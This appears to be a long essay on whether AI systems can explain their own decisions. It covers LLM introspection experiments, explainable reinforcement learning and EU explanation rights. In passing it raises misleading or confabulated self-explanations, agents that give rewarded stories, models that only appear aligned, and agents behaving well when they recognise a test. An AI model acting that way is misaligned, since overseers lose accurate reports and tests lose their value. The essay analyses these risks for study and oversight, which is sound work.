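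Aoki and colleagues asked whether models can control such a state when the text offers no clue. Each model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score that the researchers secretly computed from its internal states. They found no reliable control across four models and three sets of sentences. In one set, the measured state drifted upwards even when the scores were random.

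In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations and found that they did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Singh and colleagues point out, as Binder and colleagues did, that a model could succeed by working out the answer it would give and then reporting the property it was asked about. It could therefore predict its behaviour without knowing the reasons for it.

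The advantage may not even be specific to the self. In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested models' judgements about language and found that a model predicts another model better the more alike the two are. A model predicted itself no better than expected from similarity alone.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared a model's explanations of its own internals with other models' explanations of them. For one task, they trained several models, including a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, to describe what kind of text each direction in Llama-3.1-8B's internal states responds to. For example, a direction that responds to Tokyo, Paris and NYC might represent city names.

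| Model giving the description | Single features | Whole internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after alignment | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The first column shows how well the descriptions matched reference descriptions, as scored by another language model. The second shows how well the descriptions predicted the target's activity, as a correlation multiplied by 100. For the last row, the researchers first trained the larger model to translate the target's internal states into its own.

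The target model beat Qwen and the much larger Llama, but closely related models did about as well. Translation also recovered much of Llama's deficit. Li and colleagues call this privileged access and say that similarity between internal states predicts it. By Song and colleagues' definition, however, an advantage shared by a closely related model is not privileged, and this one seems to come from having similar internal states.

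In another task, they added a hint that could drive the answer, such as "Hint: B", to multiple-choice questions and asked whether the target's answer would change without it, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B got both parts right for 83.4 per cent of questions about Qwen3-8B, against 58.1 per cent for a trained Llama-3.1-8B. Without this training, Qwen3-8B was right for 8.9 per cent. It predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that about half of the answers would change.

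The trained copy could have succeeded by rehearsal, working out what it would answer without the hint. This is a legitimate way to discover that the hint mattered, much as the two-door agent could calculate its choice for an imagined round. But training also changes the model, so the copy is describing the model as it was before training. An outsider can also check the copy's report by deleting the hint and running the original model again, which is how the researchers obtained the correct answers.

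Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations that nobody had specially trained. Each of 18 models judged cases such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its judgement. Five other models then predicted its judgement of a similar real case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without it and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the measure is

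$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

This is the share of possible improvement that the explanation produces. If an explanation raised accuracy from 70 to 78 per cent, for example, the share would be 8/30, or about 27 per cent. The actual shares ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across 7,000 pairs of cases.

A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanation draws on self-knowledge that outsiders lack. The result shows that the explanations contain something specific to the model. But an outsider explaining the same answer will give reasons that would have led it to that answer, which may differ from the model's. A model could therefore do better by restating its general leanings, without access to what decided the case.

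Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the men. In most of the other tasks, sensitive characteristics were not the main source of misleading explanations. When models predicted income, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the person's education or occupation changed, but not if their sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant facts, and less often hide a bias.

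### Planted thoughts

None of these comparisons shows how a model produces its report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, investigated this by first planting a known internal state in a model and then asking the model whether it noticed anything.

To plant the concept of bread, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's internal state just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for other words. The difference, $v$, represents bread. During a later conversation Lindsey added it to the internal state $h$ at one layer:

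$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that a researcher might have injected a "thought" into the model's mind and asked whether the model detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before naming the concept and then named the right one. The order matters because a model that had already written about bread could infer the injection from its own words.

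Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when thoughts were injected at the best strength and at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other Claude models did worse.

Failures were often odd. In one trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Stronger injections made its answers incoherent. The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the concept.

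An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested for this with unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. But Victor Godet found that injections moved another model, Mistral-22B, towards yes by a similar amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or about whether 1 + 1 = 3. Godet later found that Mistral-22B could still detect injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers.

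In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how detection works, mainly in Google's Gemma3-27B. They broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that researchers can track and alter separately. Some late features, called gates, promote the answer "no" and are active by default. A great many earlier features, called evidence carriers, respond to particular kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

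The model can therefore answer "yes" because a disturbance suppresses its default answer of "no". Naming the injected concept depends largely on other, later parts of the network. This fits Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's finding that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the concept, and that they then often guess a common word.

Before developers tuned Gemma to converse, it could not detect injected thoughts. It claimed to detect one in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not one was present. Another model, OLMo, first showed the ability when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Gemma's tuning also seems to limit detection. After Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction responsible for refusing requests, detection at a low injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

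Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found another signal that can be missing from ordinary answers. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the model could detect the injection only through traces in its stored internal states. They also measured the probability of "yes", which can reveal a change too small to show in the answers.

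With a plain question, an injection raised that probability only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might gain access to its earlier states, an injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. The signal was much stronger in the middle and late layers, where it peaked close to certainty, and it faded just before the output.

The researchers also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. Under the best prompt, the late layers identified "programming" almost every time and "death" 89 per cent of the time, but never identified "cats" or "bread". Random noise could not produce this pattern, so the model had retained information about the particular concept.

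The role of the document is harder to interpret. It improved detection in Qwen but reduced accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent (chance is 50 per cent). Injections also shifted answers to some confusing questions unrelated to introspection, such as whether snakes have eyelids, towards "yes". These shifts were as large as 25.8 points, compared with a maximum of 39.1 points for the questions about injected thoughts.

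### An intervention or just something unusual?

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my internal state" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding a "gaslighting" condition, in which they changed only the prompt, filling it with statements such as "You are obsessed with sushi."

When Gemma-3-27B could answer only that there was or was not an injected thought, it reported one in 10.9 per cent of real injections and 48.5 per cent of gaslighting trials. The unfair choice of answers makes this weaker evidence against introspection than it appears. A model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about sushi has some reason to agree that someone put a thought in its mind.

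A test with a third answer, that the researcher had manipulated the prompt, is more informative. Llama-3.1-70B gave these answers under one wording of the question, in per cent:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a concept | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Gaslighting | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

The model clearly responded to injections but could barely distinguish them from gaslighting. When it reported either kind of interference, it chose "injected thought" 52 per cent of the time after an injection and 38 per cent of the time after gaslighting. Results also varied widely between concepts. Singh and colleagues conclude that models may detect a general irregularity rather than specifically an intervention on their internal states.

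Macar and colleagues' account of the mechanism is compatible with this conclusion, since it holds that many kinds of disturbance suppress the same default "no". A result from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues is also compatible with it. With the same explanatory document, their model detected injections with 70 per cent accuracy when the prompt correctly said that researchers had changed its internal states, and 84 per cent when the prompt wrongly said that they had retrained it. The model could evidently detect that something had happened without identifying what it was.

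The test is less decisive against the models than it might appear. Llama answered "nothing" to more than half of the gaslighting prompts, even though the manipulation was visible in the text, so it may have had trouble with the task itself as well as with reading its internals. In Llama's main test, Singh and colleagues also made the injection in one of the first layers, where it may resemble a change in the input. Lindsey's best results came from much deeper injections, in Claude models that outsiders could not test in this way.

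Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept much of the objection. They say they have not tested whether their hidden signal distinguishes an injection from a manipulated prompt, and they do not claim to have shown that the model monitors its own thinking. Singh and colleagues don't claim that models lack introspection. They expect that training could teach a model to tell the two interventions apart, but they argue that even this ability would not show that the model met their second-order condition.

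### From internal states to reasons

An agent can have access to an internal state that plays no part in its reasons for a choice. If a researcher inserts a representation of "bread" into a model, and the model detects and reports it, the report is grounded in that state, but the state did not lead the model to choose anything. Detecting an injected concept is therefore different from identifying the reasons for a choice.

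Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing why a model acted. Lindsey asked Claude for the word that came to mind as it read an unrelated sentence, and replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had planted the concept of bread in Claude's internal states while it read the sentence, Claude more often accepted the word as its own. Planting the concept after the replaced answer had no similar effect.

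The model's answer about what it had intended therefore depended on its internal states before the word appeared. Someone who saw only the conversation would have had no reason to change their answer. In this respect the model did better than the people in the choice-blindness experiments, who mostly accepted a photograph they had rejected.

Its explanations were no better than theirs, though. After accepting the word, the model made up a story about why the sentence had brought bread to mind, when the real cause was the injection. It had some access to an apparent intention but none to its source. Lindsey also notes that models can misdescribe how they do calculations, even when no one has injected anything.

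The preference experiments remain the best evidence about reasons, because the weights the models reported did determine which options they chose. But these experiments concern standing preferences, which stay the same from one choice to the next and which a model can learn as facts. The two-door agent's reasons can change after a single disappointment, and a good explanation has to change with them. Atkinson and colleagues switched whole components on and off, which is a much coarser intervention than resetting one weight. A sharper test would reverse Gregor Samsa's dislike of noise inside the model, without further training, and check whether the next choice and the next report both changed.

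## What the demand for explainable AI asks for

Researchers have found that some language models report their own preferences accurately, but have rarely been able to show that the reports are grounded. How much this matters depends on who wants the explanation and how they plan to use it.

Bekkemoen's (2023) review of 189 studies, *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, traces the need for explanations to a gap between what a system learns to maximise and what people care about once it is in use. For example, a delivery robot's reward might count parcels but leave out how the robot treats pedestrians. Nobody can specify in advance everything that matters to people, so they ask why a system acted as it did partly to find out what its reward left out.

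### Four people who ask why

A person contesting a decision wants to know what to challenge. Suppose a lender's program adds up points and approves anyone with at least 50. An applicant scores 45, having lost 10 points for her address and 10 for her short record of paying bills. Removing just one of these deductions would have raised her score to 55. The lender can truthfully tell her that a longer record would have got her the loan, without mentioning the deduction for her address, which she might have had legal grounds to challenge.

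An accurate report is therefore enough for her only if it covers every factor that could have changed the result. The report doesn't have to be grounded, because anyone with the program can find those factors by rerunning it with different details. If the program keeps learning, they need a copy saved on the day of the decision, since today's version may decide differently, like the two-door agent after a disappointment.

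An operator, such as a doctor using a diagnostic program, has to judge when to rely on the system. The doctor wants to know whether the program is wrong about a particular patient. Accurate reports are enough when patients resemble those in the tests. The doctor has more reason to want grounded reports for unfamiliar patients, because a side copy that agreed with the program's decisions in every test may stop agreeing when conditions change.

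Engineers want explanations that help them find faults. Bekkemoen cites an image classifier that could use a watermark to decide what a picture showed. An accurate report that the classifier relied on the watermark would be enough to expose this fault, and an engineer could then retrain it on pictures without watermarks. To repair the network directly, the engineer would need a grounded report. If the report came from a side copy, editing that copy would remove the watermark from the report without stopping the classifier from using it.

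A regulator assigning responsibility may have to decide between the developer who chose the training data, the company that bought the system for an unsuitable purpose and the employee who ignored a warning. Much of the evidence is in contracts and records, not in the system. An accurate report is enough to establish whether the system used a forbidden factor, and the regulator can check the report by changing that factor. But if an agent gave a customer false information, the developer's mistake may have been to reward pleasing answers or to train the agent on bad data. To tell which, the regulator needs to know whether the agent had the right information when it answered, which requires a grounded report.

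### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. That person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller, the organisation responsible for processing the data.

The Court of Justice settled much of what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

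The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that for a credit profile it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. AIXI shows why a formula is not enough. Hutter's one-line expression, together with the agent's history, determines every choice AIXI makes, but a refused customer would learn nothing useful from it.

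A statement about what different data would have changed is a counterfactual, and it only has to be accurate. The words "actually applied" seem to require more, since they exclude an account of another procedure that gives the same result. The Court did not discuss this difference, but it held that the agency must explain how it reached its real assessment if that differed from the one it had described.

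Checking the explanation is harder. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the customer's value for each factor, and other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Austrian court feared that without such material, companies could give false explanations. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets normally override the customer's right.

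Credit agencies cannot easily avoid these duties by saying that someone else made the final decision. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the Court held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a person or organisation bases a decision on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the "high-risk" uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page entitles anyone seriously affected by such a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The right exists only where no other EU law already provides it, and a commentary from the Dutch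 research programme AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited practical effect because the GDPR overshadows it.

Article 13 sets out the duties of the provider, usually the developer, to the deployer. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it properly. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, they must also come with instructions covering the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks and logs. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

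An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 was not postponed, so it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so it is unclear what anyone can claim under Article 86 before December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

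The same regulation gives the EU's AI Office new powers over the systems it supervises, including those built into very large online platforms. The office can order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, and can fine companies that send it false or misleading information.

All of these duties fall on organisations. No provision requires an AI system to explain itself, or requires anyone to believe a system that does. Article 13 comes closest, but a provider whose system cannot explain its output has nothing to describe there. A company could let a language model write its explanations, but it would still be answerable for them. A confabulated explanation would presumably fail the Court's test, because it would not describe the procedure actually applied.

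### Explaining an agent from its behaviour

The law accepts explanations from any source, so an outsider can supply them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers more than 250 papers and sorts their methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. Many of these methods need only a record of the agent's behaviour or the chance to test the agent in new situations.

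The simplest method is to change the situation and see whether the action changes, as when someone moves the lamp in front of the two-door agent. Researchers can do the same for longer plans. If a user asks why the agent did not take another route, one method turns the question into an alternative policy, simulates it, and compares the consequences with those of the agent's own policy. Saulières notes that work on reinforcement learning has made little use of counterfactuals.

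The number of experiments grows quickly. Testing 20 yes-or-no factors one at a time takes 20 trials, and testing every pair takes another 190. For some decisions, this method fails altogether. If 10,000 small cues decide the two-door agent's choice, an outsider could reverse each one in turn, see no change and conclude that no cue mattered. If 5,200 of those cues favoured the left door, the agent would switch only after someone reversed more than 200 of the 5,200 at once.

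A policy summary shows people selected episodes of an agent's behaviour to give them a general idea of what it can do. The selection matters because if the lamp is on the left in every episode, people cannot tell whether the agent follows the lamp.

Other researchers build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the agent in a form people can read, such as a tree of yes-or-no questions. Saulières describes one with 1.1 per cent as many parameters as the neural network it imitated. In another experiment, on a version of the video game *Mario*, a deeper tree played more like the original agent but was harder to understand.

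Even a close imitation can go wrong over a long task. If a surrogate picks the agent's action 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of matching the agent for 100 steps in a row is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6 per cent. A surrogate can also match every recorded action for the wrong reason, as "open the left door" does while the lamp stays on the left. It is then an accurate description of the record and a false explanation of the agent.

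### Looking inside

An outsider who can inspect the agent's internals may be able to tell such explanations apart without waiting for the lamp to move. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives another reason to inspect them, which is that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. But people have to interpret what they find, and they can easily misinterpret it.

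A common example is the saliency map, a heat map laid over the image an agent receives that is brightest where a small change would most affect the agent's output. Some methods blur one patch of the image at a time and measure the effect, while others calculate the effect from the network's internal connections.

Researchers have used these maps to explain an agent that plays *Breakout*, a game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Good players open a tunnel at one side so the ball can destroy bricks from behind. The maps highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests the agent has learned to aim for it.

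Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this reading in a version of the game that let them rearrange the objects. They shifted the bricks sideways, reflected them left to right, and reflected the bricks, ball and paddle together. Each change left a tunnel in the wall. If the bright area represented the idea of a tunnel, it should have moved with the tunnel, but it did not keep the same pattern or strength.

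The test shows that the original map was poor evidence for the general claim, but it doesn't prove that the agent never aims at tunnels. It compared maps, not where the agent sent the ball, and the agent may have learned to aim at a tunnel in one particular place.

Atrey and colleagues also searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. For all 46, the papers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and for 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three. One paper claimed that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, which would be hard to refute by experiment. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses, then testing them by changing the game.

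### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Bush, Chung and colleagues did include such a test in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is model-free, yet it behaves as if it plans, and it does better when given extra computing time before it moves.

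To look for plans, the researchers had to guess what a plan would consist of. They chose two concepts for each square of the grid: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict these values from the agent's internal states. The agent's network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square. A probe multiplies those 32 numbers by one set of weights for each of the five values, so it has only 160 weights. A probe that small is unlikely to compute a plan by itself. The researchers also trained similar probes on the board alone, and these did far worse. The agent's internal states therefore contained information about its future moves that the probes could not easily get from the board.

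When the researchers drew the probes' readings as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with a gap or another flaw. The paths developed as the agent computed. In one example, the agent began with an obvious route, dropped it when it proved impossible, and built a longer one. It extended some paths forward from a box and others backward from a target, and worked on several at once.

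All this could still have been a record of the plan that played no part in choosing moves. The researchers therefore altered the plans inside the network and found that they could steer the agent into forming and carrying out different ones. This makes "it moved up in order to push that box to the left-hand target" a well-supported explanation, even though the agent has no words to report it.

The researchers found the two concepts they looked for, but their probes would have missed any other concept the agent used. Sokoban suits this method because the game takes place on a grid and the agent's network has the same layout. But an agent that handles loan applications has no such grid on which to draw arrows.

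The Sokoban player shows that an agent can learn to plan without a built-in model. Kim and Lee's universal agent is also model-free, but that label describes how designers set an agent up. Outsiders therefore cannot assume from the label alone that the agent chooses without considering a plan, and they cannot tell which explanations would be true of it after training.

### What the agent itself can add

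The remaining source is the agent's own report. It is by far the easiest to obtain, and it can cover matters that no outsider thought to investigate. But the agent may confabulate, as people do, or say whatever earns reward.

| Source | Cost | Reach | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with behaviour only | Many trials, often on a simulator or saved copy | Anything that changes behaviour in the situations tried | Mistaking a rule that fits the record for the agent's own |
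| Outsider with the internals | Expert work on each system, and a guess about what to look for | States that the agent never reports | Reading a human idea into a pattern |
| The agent itself | One question, plus the cost of checking the answer | Whatever it can access and express | A plausible or well-rewarded story |

An agent's self-reports and outsiders' tests work better together. If a decision could depend on any pair out of 1,000 factors, there are 499,500 possible pairs, too many for most outsiders to test. If the agent names two factors, an outsider can test that pair in one trial. The report is useful even if it is right only one time in ten, because a wrong answer wastes only one trial. Atrey and colleagues advise treating saliency maps as hypotheses and testing them, and this advice applies equally well to self-reports.

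This only works when someone can carry out the test. A customer refused a phone contract cannot rerun the credit agency's program, so the value of any explanation to her depends on whether a regulator, court or independent expert can check it.

### Should people be able to read the system in the first place?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should stop trying to explain black boxes and use models that people can read from the start. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Bekkemoen similarly calls uninterpretable systems unacceptable in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and finance.

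Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. One of her main examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and which the news organisation ProPublica accused of racial bias. Rudin and colleagues produced a few short rules using only age, sex and past offences, and found that they predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS.

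The argument about mismatch is strong against surrogates, which are meant to stand in for the whole model, but weaker against an explanation of one decision. "Because it was lit" can be entirely true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the two-door agent. Rudin replies that a true explanation may leave out too much to be useful, and the lender who never mentions the address is a good example.

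A learner cannot be both universal and readable in Rudin's sense. Engineers could restrict its hypotheses to short rules in plain language, as in the two-door example, but it could then never learn an environment that follows no such rule. Legg's theorem on the complexity of good predictors also supports this conclusion.

However, Rudin's proposal concerns particular decisions, and a lender does not need an agent that can learn any computable world. The lender could even use a powerful learner to find a good rule, write the rule down and switch the learner off. In the two-door world, the rule would be "open the lit door". People could read and challenge it, but anyone or anything following it would still open the lit door after the lamp no longer indicated which door to open.

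Others think that thorough testing can replace explanation. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still cannot fully explain why lithium steadies mood. They rely on both drugs because trials show that they work. London warns that insisting on explanations could lead hospitals to choose a less accurate program and so harm patients.

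Testing can indeed support strong claims about a fixed system. If a program makes no mistakes in $n$ independent trials, then with 95 per cent confidence its error rate is below roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

so 3,000 trials without a mistake suggest an error rate below one in 1,000. This helps the doctor who has to decide whether to rely on the program. It does much less for a patient who suspects that theirs is the one case in 1,000.

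Such a figure applies only to the system tested, under similar conditions, and a universal learner keeps changing. Aspirin works the same way from one day to the next, but a single disappointing reward is enough to make the two-door agent change its policy. Engineers could freeze the agent before testing it, but they would lose the learning that made it worth building. An agent that can recognise a test also has a reason to behave well during it if the result affects its later reward. London's argument therefore applies much better to a diagnostic program that never changes after approval than to AIXI.

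John Zerilli and colleagues objected, also in 2019, that critics of AI apply a double standard. People cannot inspect the processes behind their own decisions either, yet nobody requires judges to describe their brain activity. Judges explain their decisions in terms of beliefs and aims, and Zerilli and colleagues think similar reasons should normally be enough from a machine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance.

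AIXI suits the intentional stance unusually well. Its weights function like beliefs and its reward like an aim, so "it thought the lamp marked the better door, and it wanted the reward" is close to a literal description. An outsider who knew the weights could give this explanation without the agent's help. But AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and many may not correspond to any belief that a person could express. Someone who describes them as beliefs about lamps could make the same mistake as the researchers who saw tunnels in a heat map.

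People are fairly good at reporting considerations they deliberately weighed, but very bad at reporting influences they never noticed. A machine that met the human standard might therefore be good at explaining why it preferred one flat to another, but poor at reporting whether an applicant's name had affected its decision. A person contesting a decision often most needs to know about these unnoticed influences.

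The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard. They argue that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people, and apply their argument to automated transport. There are practical reasons to agree. A biased loan officer affects only the applicants that officer handles, but a lender can run a biased program on every application it receives. After a crash, "I did not think anyone was crossing" might be an acceptable explanation from a human driver. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, engineers need to know why it failed to detect the person, because every car with the same software may have the same fault.

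Machines can also meet demands that people cannot. An engineer can save a copy of a program before it decides a case and rerun the case with a different defendant, which nobody can do with a judge. The engineer can also log the values behind each choice. AIXI would need an infinitely long log, but an approximation could store everything needed to rerun its decisions.

An engineer or regulator could use such a log to reconstruct a decision exactly. The Austrian customer would need more, because the Court's ruling entitles her to a short explanation in plain language. Someone would still have to find the few entries that decided her case and describe them in words she could use to challenge the decision.
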